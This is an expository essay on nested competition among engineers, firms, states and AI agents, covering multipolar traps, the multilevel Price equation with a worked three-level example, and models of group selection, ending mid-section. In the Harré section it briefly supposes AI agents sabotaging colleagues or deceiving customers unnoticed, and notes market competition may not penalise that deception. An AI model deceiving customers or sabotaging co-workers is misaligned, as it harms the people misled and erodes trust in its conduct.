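# Nested competition among individuals, firms, states and AI agents, and whether its pressures compound

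## What is nested competition, and why might it force people to give up what they value?

Nested competition is competition at two or more levels at once, where the rivals at one level are parts of the rivals at the next. Employees compete for promotion inside firms, firms compete for customers inside states, and states compete for wealth and military power. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now compete within and across all three levels. Biology has the same structure, with cells competing inside bodies that compete with other bodies. Nesting might make people sacrifice things they care about, even where the rivals at any one level could have agreed to stop.

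Consider an engineer at a company that builds AI systems who thinks the next model needs two more months of testing. A colleague is willing to sign off now, and managers promote people who deliver on time, so the engineer who holds out may lose the promotion. If the engineers all agree to insist on the two months, their company releases its model after its competitors do and loses customers to them. If every company in the country accepts the delay, perhaps because the government requires it, companies in a rival state use the two months to pull ahead, and ministers at home, who are considering military uses of the technology, begin to regret the rule. Each agreement solves the problem among the people who made it but leaves them, as a group, exposed to an outside competitor.

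The engineers here form one level, the companies another and the states a third. A level is a set of rivals of one kind. These rivals usually sit inside the units of the level above, but copies of one AI model can work for competing firms in several countries at the same time. A value is anything that people care about for its own sake and that may weaken them as competitors, such as safety, honesty or leisure. Some testing helps a firm compete because it catches faults that would have driven customers away. The conflict arises only over testing that a firm would do for safety's sake and not for sales.

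### How rivals at one level trap themselves

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but they both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists.

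Two firms deciding how long to test a product can face the same choice. In the table, 4 is a firm's best outcome, 1 is its worst, and Firm A's result comes first.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A ships early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by shipping early and 3 by testing. If B ships early, A gets 2 by shipping early and 1 by testing. Shipping early is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both ship early and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested. Neither can do better by changing course alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In general, the dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff to a lone defector, R (reward) is the payoff to each when both cooperate, P (punishment) is the payoff to each when both defect, and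 S (sucker) is the payoff to a lone cooperator.

The argument uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes for each firm. It never compares A's gains with B's, so it applies to a large firm and a start-up as well as to two equals. But it does depend on the ranking. If lawsuits over early release pushed T below R, a firm would have no reason to release early when its rival tested fully.

Rivals who expect to keep meeting can also restrain one another without any authority above them. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, pointed out that in a game with no fixed last round, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again. If both players follow that policy and care enough about later rounds, they are in equilibrium.

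When there are many rivals, the same structure creates a multipolar trap, in which each rival gains by sacrificing a value but all end up worse off when they all do so. The way out is coordination through an agreement, rule or authority that lets rivals give up a harmful form of competition together.

### Selection and incentive pressure

Much competitive change involves less deliberate choice than the payoff table implies. The essay *Unconscious Economics* describes three ways an incentive can change behaviour, and one of its examples is a video site that pays by the view. Some video makers deliberately write misleading titles. Others make what they like, notice what did well and do more of it, so they drift the same way without planning to. Still others wrote sensational titles all along, and they gain viewers and influence at the expense of those who did not, so the site changes even if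 no video maker changes what they do.

Only the last of these is selection, meaning that a population changes because some variants survive, grow or are copied more than others. The other two are incentive pressure, in which existing rivals change their behaviour to keep up, without being replaced. Raymond Douglas's essay *Optimisation* (2026) warns against confusing behaviour that a process has selected for an outcome with behaviour that someone guides by predicting the outcome. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to, whereas a hacker deliberately looks for a way into a secure system. Someone who mistakes selection for design will look for a person to blame or a group that could stop the process, even though neither may exist.

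Selection can also make a firm behave in ways that nearly everyone in it would reject. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) imagines an AI company that must either take a 10% risk of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market for certain. If applicants' estimates of the risk vary widely and the company hires those who think it is small, its staff will approve the gamble in good faith. Firing objectors has a similar effect, since an employee who expects to be replaced by someone more compliant sees little point in objecting. The essay offers these as possible mechanisms and does not measure them. An OpenAI employee who replied to it called selective hiring "very real" and said that worried colleagues often left by choice, but knew of hardly anyone the company had fired for such worries.

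An agreement among current rivals can relieve incentive pressure, because each was only trying to keep up with the others. But it does not relieve selection pressure unless it also binds newcomers.

### Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, traced sweatshops, arms races, cancer and the politics of campaign money to one mechanism. Rivals compete for something, such as profit or votes, and find that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest must copy them or lose out. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process repeats when the next such opportunity appears. Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg; it originally belonged to the god to whom parents were supposed to have sacrificed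 their children in exchange for victory in war.

Alexander's purest case is an imaginary island of rats that have time to make art. They multiply to ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect gives up art to forage for longer, and in each generation its members are slightly less likely to starve than other rats. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revived it would die out. No rat had to change its mind for this to happen. A garment factory owner, by contrast, responds to competition deliberately. He might like to pay his workers more, but he doesn't because he knows that cheaper competitors would ruin him. Alexander also describes milder competition that stalls reform without putting anyone out of business. For example, scientists might all welcome a stricter statistical method if everyone adopted it, but each would lose publications by adopting it alone.

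If the mechanism were unopposed, little of value would be left by now. Alexander gives four reasons why it has not run its course.

Spare resources can ease the pressure to compete. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they need not compete. This gives them slack, which is room to act on something other than winning without being eliminated. Slack at one level does not automatically reach another. An employer may judge its staff over five years, while an employee with loans to repay still needs this year's bonus.

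In a later essay, *Studies On Slack*, Alexander argued that slack can also produce stronger competitors. Suppose an eye needs three separate mutations, each of which adds 1% to an animal's food needs and is useless without the other two. Under perfect competition, any animal with only one of the mutations dies, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, such animals sometimes survive long enough for the other two to appear. With no competition, though, the finished eye would not spread. No animal can choose on its own to compete less, however much the species would gain, so rivals may need to coordinate to get slack.

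Physical limits also restrain competitive pressure. A slave owner who stopped feeding his workers would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable before it reaches its worst.

Competition can also serve people, because buyers and workers are free to go elsewhere. A coffee plantation would lose customers if its coffee got worse, and pickers if it paid too little. Alexander thought this protection was fragile. It would fail if the plantation found a pesticide that harmed customers without their knowledge, or a robot that could replace the pickers, and it does not cover things that neither group cares about, such as a rare bird living on the land.

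The remaining brake is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments enforce laws through police, and students can enforce a rule against cheating by shunning those who break it. He expected advancing technology to weaken all four brakes, but his critics dispute this.

According to the essay, competition occurs even within the institutions that keep others out of traps. Their members compete for jobs and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own. Competition also occurs between societies. A society that restrains itself at home can still lose to foreigners, join their race, or spend more and more on keeping them out.

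### The compounding argument

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument that goes beyond the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. For the value of careful testing it runs as follows.

1. There is a race at each level: among engineers, among firms and among states.
2. Each of these races rewards those who give up the same value.
3. Rivals who restrain themselves at one level lose ground at another.
4. Therefore the value is lost, even if the rivals at each level could have coordinated had theirs been the only race.

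The last clause is the new part. The engineers could keep to a testing rule if their firm had no competitors. The firms could keep to a pact if their government had no foreign rival. The governments could keep to a treaty if nobody at home were pushing them to break it. On this argument, people could solve any one of these problems alone but cannot solve them when all three occur together. This is compounding, in which races at several levels together destroy more of a value than the same races would separately.

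Under Premise 3, the loss can come from competition at the level above or the level below. Engineers who hold back expose their firm to competition from other firms. When a government signs a treaty, its own companies may evade the terms or move abroad. The premise can also hold in two different senses. Competition at another level may increase what people lose by holding back, so that they give up more of the value than they otherwise would. It may also break the agreement itself, regardless of how much they lose by holding back.

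### Four ways in which levels can combine

Whether the premises hold in a given case depends on how its levels bear on one another. There are four possibilities.

- Levels add when they reward the same sacrifice: the engineer who skips tests wins a promotion, and the firm that skips them wins customers.
- Levels oppose one another when conduct that wins at one loses at the other: an executive rises by flattering superiors, and the firm falls behind because nobody is improving its products.
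- One level suppresses another when the larger unit removes its parts' chances to gain at one another's expense: a state jails thieves, and its citizens stop living by robbery.
- One level blocks another's agreement when a race at the first keeps rivals at the second from making or keeping a deal: firms agree on a testing period, and their government forbids it for fear of a foreign rival.

The argument that these pressures compound requires pressures from different levels to add up, as stated in premise 2, and something like blocking to support premise 3. Pressures that oppose each other conflict with premise 2, and if one level successfully suppresses competition at another, one of the races in premise 1 no longer exists.

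*Studies On Slack* is mostly about opposition between levels of competition and how it can lead the outer level to suppress the inner one. A worker may do best by watching videos while colleagues do the work, but a firm full of such workers loses to other firms. Competition among firms therefore favours those with rules that discourage idleness, such as performance reviews. Alexander sees the same pattern in bodies that destroy cancerous cells and in cultures that forbid murder. The pattern requires an outer unit that imposes rules on its parts and whose success depends on how they behave. Foxes that breed until they run out of rabbits belong to no such unit. Alexander also relays an account in which Eddie Lampert, chief executive of the retailer Sears, made its departments trade with one another as if in a market, which contributed to the company's collapse. There can also be more than two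 levels. Ideas compete for a person's belief, people succeed or fail partly by how they judge ideas, and communities may rise or fall by the habits of judgement they encourage.

A value can still be lost after competition within a group ends. A firm that eliminates office politics has more time to work on beating its competitors to market, and it may do so by cutting back on testing. The same two levels of competition can also interact in different ways. Competition between firms can work against an employee who hides bad sales figures from management, because a misinformed firm makes poor decisions, and at the same time reward one who hides a product's faults from customers.

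## Do selection effects at different levels add up or cancel out?

Selection effects at different levels can add up or cancel out. At each level, those who keep a value may grow faster or slower than those who give it up, and the overall result is a sum of these differences. The American geneticist George Price worked out how to calculate it in the early 1970s.

### The Price equation

Suppose z records whether a member of a population keeps some value, with z = 1 for a keeper and z = 0 for anyone else. The average of z is then the keepers' share of the population. Let w be a member's relative fitness: the number of places that the member fills in the next period, in person or through successors, divided by the average number. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, writes Price's equation as

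Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left-hand side is the change in the keepers' share, which the right-hand side splits into two parts. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with z, is positive if keepers tend to leave more successors than other members and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E(w Δz) is the average difference between members and their successors, with more weight on members who have more successors.

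*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives a two-line derivation. Let q be a type's share of the current population, and q′ the share of the later population that descends from it. Let z and z′ be the average trait values of the type and of its descendants. The total change in the population's average trait value is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z), which is the equation above in different notation.

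The covariance term measures selection. Changes caused by incentive pressure belong in the other term, because a firm that cuts its testing to survive counts as its own successor and has changed. That term also includes all other changes not due to selection, even those caused by chance events such as lightning strikes.

Nothing in the derivation requires the units to be individuals. If they are groups, the covariance compares whole groups, and the remaining term holds whatever happens inside them. But the share inside a group also changes because some members outgrow others, so the same equation applies there too. For groups of equal size whose members' successors resemble them, the result is

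Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]

where W and Z are a group's average fitness and average z. Cov(W, Z) is the between-group term, and the average of the covariances inside groups is the within-group term. If the groups belong to larger blocs, one starts with the blocs and opens up the remainder twice:

Δz̄ = Cov between blocs + average Cov between groups in a bloc + average Cov between members of a group

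Each additional level of selection adds a term. Levels reinforce each other when their terms have the same sign and oppose each other when the signs differ. In the textbook case of opposition, cooperators do worse than defectors in their own group, but groups with many cooperators do better than groups with few.

### A three-level example

In an example with invented numbers, forty engineers work in four firms of ten, two in bloc X and two in bloc Y. Some engineers, called keepers, insist on full testing. Everyone at a careful firm gains from its reputation, but promotions go to those who ship early. An engineer's fitness is therefore 1 plus twice the share of the firm's engineers who are keepers, minus 0.3 if the engineer is a keeper. Fitness here is absolute, meaning it counts the posts that each engineer, and people trained in the same habits, will fill in the next period.

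| | Keepers at the start | Fitness of a keeper | Fitness of a non-keeper | Keepers' share before | Keepers' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X1 | 8 of 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 0.780 |
| Firm X2 | 2 of 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.164 |
| **Bloc X** | 10 of 20 | | | 0.50 | 0.557 |
| Firm Y1 | 4 of 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.357 |
| Firm Y2 | 0 of 10 | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bloc Y** | 4 of 20 | | | 0.20 | 0.224 |

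No firm ends with a larger share of keepers than it began with. In X1, for instance, 8 keepers become 18.4 and 2 non-keepers become 5.2, so the keepers' share falls from 80% to 78%. Yet the keepers' share rises in both blocs. In bloc X, it rises because X1, which has most of the bloc's keepers, grows from 10 to 23.6, while X2 grows only to 13.4. Over all forty engineers, the keepers' share rises from 35% to 41.7%.

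Now suppose that rivalry between the blocs triples Y's growth, perhaps because Y has cheaper energy or has won a war. The share of keepers still rises to 0.557 in X and to 0.224 in Y. But Y, where keepers are scarce, now makes up more than two thirds of the total, so the overall share falls from 0.35 to 0.329. It falls whenever Y's growth is more than about 2.3 times its original level.

The Price equation shows where the change came from. The figures are percentage points of the keepers' share.

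| Source of change | Without rivalry between blocs | With Y's growth tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Between blocs | +2.4 | −5.5 |
| Between firms in the same bloc | +6.9 | +6.1 |
| Between engineers in the same firm | −2.6 | −2.7 |
| **Total** | **+6.7** | **−2.1** |

With Y's growth tripled, the effects of selection at the top and bottom levels have the same sign and together outweigh the effect at the middle level. Many evolutionary writers expect only selection at lower levels to cause harm. ProSocial World (2024), for example, proposes a rule that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels. This fits the example without rivalry between blocs, but with rivalry the larger loss comes from the top. The equation allows any sign at any level, so each case requires checking whether the winners at that level are the ones who kept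 the value.

The equation always gives a plain sum, so it cannot show compounding by itself. For example, rivalry between blocs might also frighten managers into punishing careful engineers more harshly. This would raise the 0.3 penalty and increase the loss inside firms. The table would show the larger loss, but not that rivalry two levels up had caused it.

### Describing a change and explaining it

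Because the equation is an identity, it holds whatever happens. The biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield dismissed it as a tautology. They approvingly quoted van Veelen and colleagues, who had compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology in the mathematical sense, but adds that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same thing in a more useful form. In his view, the critics expect an abstract description to serve as a model of a particular case.

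The equation can describe a second round of the example correctly afterwards, but it can't predict the result because it has no rule for who moves where. Leaving aside the rivalry between blocs, if each firm keeps its own people, the keepers' share rises again, from 0.417 to 0.480. If the engineers reshuffle so that every firm has the same mix, firms no longer differ and the share falls to 0.374. Even if nobody ever moved, the rise would be temporary, because the keepers' share is falling inside every firm that has any and would eventually approach zero everywhere.

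A difference between groups may also be a by-product of differences between individuals. Imagine salespeople on commission who neither help nor hinder one another. Some offices will have more good sellers by luck and will grow faster, which counts as selection between offices under the equation. Krupp regards this as a serious defect, because the offices themselves did nothing to cause the growth.

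Contextual analysis, a statistical method meant to correct the error, estimates how a member's fitness depends on the member's own trait and, separately, on the group's average. It shows no group effect for the salespeople. For the engineers, without rivalry between blocs, it recovers the rule that generated the numbers, attributing +11.0 points to the firm's mix and −4.3 to the engineer's own choice. Price's method gives +9.3 for all differences between firms and −2.6 for differences inside them. Both pairs add up to +6.7. The splits differ because a firm full of keepers is also full of people who bear the 0.3 penalty. Price's method includes the resulting loss in the difference between firms, whereas contextual analysis attributes it to the individuals' choices.

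Contextual analysis can fail too. Krupp describes gene variants that compete for a fixed number of places in an organism's eggs or sperm. Every organism does equally well, so there is no selection between organisms. Contextual analysis still indicates some, because a variant's success depends on its partner. Much the same would happen among firms that each had a fixed number of promotions to hand out.

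Krupp therefore wants to settle the causes before the statistics. The test is whether a trait helps a group's members only by helping the group survive, or also in other ways. Some sailors on a ship may thrive while others die, but they all depend in the same way on whether the ship gets home. By this test, an engineer who can move to a competitor is less bound to the firm than a conscript is to the state, so the group-level terms for firms and states may mean different things.

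### The same change in the language of kinship

Biologists can also describe the engineers without mentioning groups. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, a trait spreads if rb > c, where c is the trait's cost to the bearer, b is the benefit the bearer gets from partners who have the trait, and r is relatedness. In the general version, which Krupp derives from the Price equation, relatedness is a purely statistical measure of how much more likely a bearer is than a non-bearer to have partners with the trait.

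Among the forty engineers, keepers make up 56% of an average keeper's nine colleagues and 24% of an average non-keeper's, so r, the difference between them, is about 0.32. The benefit from colleagues is 1.8. A keeper loses 0.3 but gets 0.2 back by raising the firm's share of keepers, so the net loss is 0.1. Since 0.32 × 1.8 is about 0.57, well above 0.1, the share of keepers should rise, and it does, by exactly the 6.7 points that the calculation by levels gave.

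Clarke writes in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that most experts now accept that the two methods are mathematically equivalent but still disagree about what the results mean. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen call a trait a group adaptation only if selection within the group is absent or negligible. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require only that selection between groups outweigh selection within them. Sober and Wilson would therefore count careful testing in the example as a group adaptation, since +9.3 outweighs −2.6, but Gardner and Grafen would not while careful engineers were still losing ground to their colleagues.

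The choice of label does not change the keepers' share, but it does affect what one expects of the firm. Gardner and Grafen reserve the word for units whose parts work towards a common purpose, and a firm whose staff still undercut one another is not yet such a unit.

### Whether the levels are independent

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, argues that selective forces at different levels cannot be separate in any deep sense, even if they are described as pulling in opposite directions. A group consists only of its members, so its properties depend on theirs, and one cannot change the members while holding the group fixed.

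The philosopher Samir Okasha answered this kind of argument by saying that a group's success must depend on something about its members, but not necessarily on how well they multiply. A human being's fitness, for instance, does not depend on having more cells. Bourrat replies that if groups have a maximum size, a group's success and its members' success in multiplying cannot diverge over the long run, because one kind of member can take over a population only by filling more and more groups. Altruists could not take over while groups of altruists were dying out. Bourrat also claims that the usual ways of splitting the Price equation fail even a weaker test of independence, and proposes a different split that passes.

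The argument about size seems weaker for firms and states than for organisms. Bourrat concedes that Okasha would be right if a group's size did not limit how much its members could multiply. A company can grow from ten people to a hundred thousand without producing a second company.

The weaker point matters in practice because the entries in such a table are a poor guide to what would happen if someone stopped competition at one level. Suppose a new rule abolished the 0.3 penalty on careful engineers. The table without rivalry between blocs puts the loss inside firms at 2.6 points, but the rule would increase the gain in the keepers' share by 3.6 points, from 6.7 to 10.3. The increase is larger because firms full of keepers bore most of the penalty, and without it they grow faster too.

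### Do firms and states undergo selection at all?

Selection in the full biological sense needs variation, inheritance and differences in survival or reproduction. Firms vary, and many fail while others grow. Economists have long used this pattern to explain why markets look rational. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* contrasts firms that choose the most profitable course with firms that choose at random and fail if they choose badly. Both processes leave a market of profitable firms.

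Inheritance is harder to find. The usual candidate is the routine, a firm's established way of doing something, which outlasts the employees who carry it out. But firms also copy routines from competitors and redesign them on purpose. The more they copy one another, the less they differ, which leaves less variation for selection between firms to act on. States are an even harder case because there are only about two hundred, they seldom disappear, and they hardly ever give rise to new ones.

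*The False Allure of Group Selection* (Pinker 2012) raises this objection to every use of natural selection to explain the success of cultures, religions and empires. Pinker argues that natural selection is a powerful idea because it shows how blind copying errors, accumulating over many generations, produce the appearance of design. Human groups lack each part of that process. People measure a group's success by its size, wealth or power rather than by the number of copies it leaves. Leaders and inventors devise new institutions deliberately, not through blind variation. And the successful group is usually the original one, with no line of descendants behind it. Rome, for example, conquered the Mediterranean without splitting into many small Romes that outbred their neighbours. Pinker says that without these features, "group selection" adds nothing to what historians already mean when they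 say that some societies had better armies or larger tax revenues.

Pinker also doubts that competition between groups breeds self-sacrifice in individuals. Early states relied on slavery and brutal punishment, and later armies on conscription and the threat of execution for desertion. Pinker reads this history as showing that organised groups beat selfish individuals, and that powerful people organise groups largely by paying, forcing or deceiving the rest. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) likewise see no obvious puzzle in human cooperation once theorists allow for intelligence, language and culture, and they attribute the apparent puzzle to oversimplified models of reciprocity.

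The example of the engineers simply assumes that firms with more keepers grow faster. If firms or states win mainly by controlling their members, selection between groups may favor obedience without favoring honesty or care.

The anthropologist Henrich replied to Pinker that group selection is one of several ways to track an evolutionary process. Researchers can often follow the same process through individuals, relatives or groups, and the best choice depends on the problem. Similarly, an engineer could track a satellite from the centre of the Earth or from a passing meteor and get the right position either way, but working from the meteor would be much harder.

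Models of cultural evolution also do not assume the gene-like copying that Pinker finds missing. Of the 38 models in Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Henrich counts 19 in which traits vary continuously and people can copy them with any amount of error. Some early models also combined deliberate problem-solving, imitation and random noise so that theorists could study how much each mattered.

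Henrich's best example of what a single-group view misses is an animal that has eaten half of a large meal. She will be equally full whether she leaves the rest for a random member of her group or lets it rot. If there is only one group, selection favours letting it rot, because feeding others raises their fitness relative to hers. If there are several groups, selection will often favour some sharing. Competition within a group can thus eliminate a value that harms its holder only by lowering her relative fitness.

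Henrich points to a study of 17 camps of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. He reports that willingness to cooperate varied much more between camps than within them, the opposite of what older theory had assumed. Selection between groups requires such variation, but it also requires that the more cooperative camps grow faster or last longer, which variation alone cannot establish. How strong competition between groups must be to protect cooperation is a separate mathematical question.

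Pinker and Henrich are partly defending different claims. Pinker argues persuasively that we shouldn't expect states or firms to be as finely adapted as eyes or wings, because they have gone through too few generations and are not copied faithfully enough. But the Price equation requires only two populations and a record of which parts of the later one came from which parts of the earlier one. If careless firms grow and careful ones shrink, the careful firms' share of the industry falls, whether or not that counts as natural selection.

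The equation also covers the deliberate change that Pinker emphasises, through the term E(w Δz), which the engineers' example set to zero. Suppose that one in five of the people who would have carried on the keepers' habits drops them to keep up with colleagues. Without any rivalry between blocs, selection still adds 6.7 percentage points to the keepers' share, but the defections take away 8.3, so the share ends at 0.334, lower than it started. Where people or firms can change their conduct quickly, such incentive pressure may matter more than all the selection terms combined.

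### Harré's equation for firms that use AI

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the multilevel Price equation to firms in which people work alongside AI agents. The trait that Harré follows is performance, meaning how well someone or some team does the job. Fitness becomes influence: whether a team gains budget and staff, or sees its practices spread. The two can diverge, since a mediocre team may be good at securing resources. The equation then has the following parts:

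change in average performance = selection between groups + selection among the people in each group + selection among the AI agents in each group + cross terms

The cross terms are new. One covariance asks whether people gain influence when the AI agents they work with perform well, and the other whether AI agents gain influence when their human partners do. (Whether AI agents really form a level of selection of their own is a separate issue.)

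The cross terms follow exactly from the algebra if the basic unit is a pair of one person and one AI agent, and the pair's performance and influence are the sums of the two partners' contributions. If people and AI agents are separate members of a team, an exact split gives a different extra term, which compares the average person with the average AI agent. Harré's version also leaves out the term for change within individuals. An AI agent that adjusts its conduct within milliseconds, as Harré says such agents can, would produce a good deal of such change.

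Harré builds an account of firms as computation around this equation. In this account, a firm is a set of linked games, and its rules change the payoffs. In the worked example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting saves a player one year in jail, whatever the other does. The firm then adds a penalty of λk years for defecting, where k counts the player's past defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so this kind of rule changes the sign of selection inside the group.

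Firms with different rules also compete. In Harré's model, a set of rules spreads if its net return, V, is above average. V is the benefit the organisation gets from the performance of its people and AI agents, minus the cost of running the rules. Harré concludes that competition can favour rules that keep AI agents aligned with human purposes. This follows only where alignment improves the performance that contributes to V. A firm benefits from stopping an AI agent from sabotaging its colleagues, but it may gain nothing from stopping one that deceives customers who never find out. In that case, competition in the model favours firms that don't pay to prevent the deception.

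Nobody has yet applied the equation to data. Harré discusses four cases: firms that trade by algorithm, an automated scheduling system at Amazon, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and the lobster fisheries of Maine. By Harré's account, Amazon's system gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, absences and protests followed, and the company eventually abandoned it. Harré reads this as selection against badly designed rules. But one withdrawn system isn't enough to calculate a covariance, which requires figures on the performance and later growth of many teams or firms. None of the four cases includes such figures, and Harré lists measuring the cross terms among the open questions.

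## Can competition between groups protect cooperation inside them?

Competition between groups can protect cooperation inside them, but in most models it has to be strong relative to the competition inside. Among the forty engineers, the overall gain in keepers could last only if competition between firms kept making up for the losses inside them. Several mathematical models show how strong competition between groups has to be.

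In these models, cooperation means behaviour that leaves an individual worse off but benefits the rest of the group. Careful testing at a firm counts as cooperation if everyone there profits from the reputation it earns, but not if it protects only people outside the firm.

### Groups that grow and split

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) starts with a simple population of m groups. A cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to raise another group member's payoff by b, and defectors give no help. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the same group. When a group outgrows its maximum size, n, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another group disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m. The model doesn't reward cooperative groups directly, so they split more often only because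 their members reproduce faster.

In this model, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the whole population than a single defector among cooperators is. Both chances may be small.

The rule depends heavily on how the population is divided. If a hundred individuals live in ten groups of ten, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. In two groups of fifty, it must be more than 26 times the cost. To take over, cooperators have to fill one group and then replace the others. They are at a disadvantage at every step of filling the group, and a larger group takes more steps to fill. A group full of cooperators splits more often than a group of defectors, and this advantage applies more times when there are more groups to replace.

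The rule depends on the restrictive assumptions that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, nobody moves between groups, and groups split so rarely that one type has usually taken over a group before it splits. It also assumes many groups, but the example has only two. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) gives a related formula for groups of fixed size, with m − 2 in place of m. If selection is equally strong at both levels, this formula requires a ratio of about 2.1 for ten groups of ten. For two groups, no ratio is high enough, so the figure of 26 is too optimistic.

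If Traulsen and Nowak's rule applied literally to 200 states of 40 million people each, cooperation would require benefits 200,000 times its cost. States do not grow and split as the model's groups do, so the exact figure means little. But its size suggests that if competition between states protects cooperation among citizens, it works through something faster than differences in birth rates, such as the copying of laws and customs.

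### How strong the competition must be

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, competition between groups is a by-product of reproduction inside them. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) extends an earlier model by Luo in which the two processes are separate, so one can be strengthened without changing the other.

Inside a group, let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The share changes at the rate

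dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group, so x falls in every mixed group. The factor x(1 − x) is close to zero when nearly everyone is the same type. A group with 99% cooperators therefore loses them slowly at first, and faster once defectors are common.

Meanwhile, whole groups copy themselves at a rate that rises with their members' average payoff, G(x). Each copy replaces another group picked at random. Among firms, this could resemble a failing company adopting a successful one's entire way of working, including its bad habits.

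The relative strength of the two processes is λ (no relation to the penalty in Harré's model). It doubles if groups copy themselves twice as often, and it halves if payoffs matter twice as much for success inside groups. With very many large groups, chance averages out, and one equation describes how f, the distribution of groups by their share of cooperators, changes over time:

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) f] + λ f [G(x) − Ḡ]

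The first term on the right moves every group towards fewer cooperators. The second makes groups more common if their average payoff is above Ḡ, the average for the whole population, and rarer if it is below.

Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds a threshold, which Cooney and colleagues write as

λ* = θ × [π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)]

The numerator contains the advantage a defector has in a group where almost everyone else cooperates. The denominator is the advantage a group of cooperators has over a group of defectors. The remaining quantity, θ, measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, θ is 1, and a tenth of the groups have more than 90% cooperators. If θ is 2, only a hundredth do, and the threshold doubles.

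Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives a partner 3. A defector among cooperators then gains 1, while a group of cooperators earns 2 more per member than a group of defectors. With θ = 1, the threshold λ* is 0.5. Cooperators die out if the strength of competition between groups, λ, is below this threshold, and above it their long-run share is 1 − λ*/λ. Half the population therefore cooperates when λ is twice the threshold, and 90% when it is ten times the threshold. For a benefit b and a cost c, cooperation survives when b/c > 1 + θ/λ, which has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's rule.

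Cooney and Mori (2022) proved in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* that such a threshold exists for a much broader class of models. Payoffs can depend on the mix of cooperators and defectors in almost any smooth way, provided that defectors always do better than cooperators inside a group and groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors.

The threshold is lower if something inside the groups already restrains defectors. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, studied groups whose members tend to meet others like themselves, or punish those who have cheated before. Suppose members are matched with their own type a quarter of the time and with a random member otherwise. In an isolated group, cooperation then needs a benefit more than four times its cost. If members meet at random but groups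 compete with λ = θ, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Combining this matching with the same competition between groups lowers the threshold to 1.6 times the cost.

An arrangement that helps cooperation in an isolated group may not help when groups compete. Cooney and colleagues considered groups whose members deal only with a fixed set of neighbours. When a member dies, its neighbours compete to fill its place. In an isolated group, cooperation does best with as few neighbours as possible, because small clusters of cooperators can protect one another. But when groups compete and λ is five times θ, giving everyone three neighbours raises the required ratio from 1.2 to 1.26. A reform that worked in one isolated firm could therefore make cooperation slightly harder to sustain in an industry of competing firms.

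### The shadow of lower-level selection

So far, stronger competition between groups has always brought the population closer to what is best for groups, but this is no longer true if groups do best with a mix of cooperators and defectors. For example, a research team might want most of its members to check one another's work but gain little from the last few because the work is already sound.

To model this, Cooney and colleagues add a term d to the payoff of two cooperators who meet. A negative d means that their efforts partly duplicate each other. If b is 3, c is 1 and d is −1.5, a group in which a share x of members cooperate has an average payoff of 2x − 1.5x². This payoff peaks at 0.67 when two thirds of the members cooperate, and is 0.5 when everyone does. As λ, the strength of competition between groups, grows without limit, the population settles on groups with one third cooperators,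 half the share that maximizes the average payoff.

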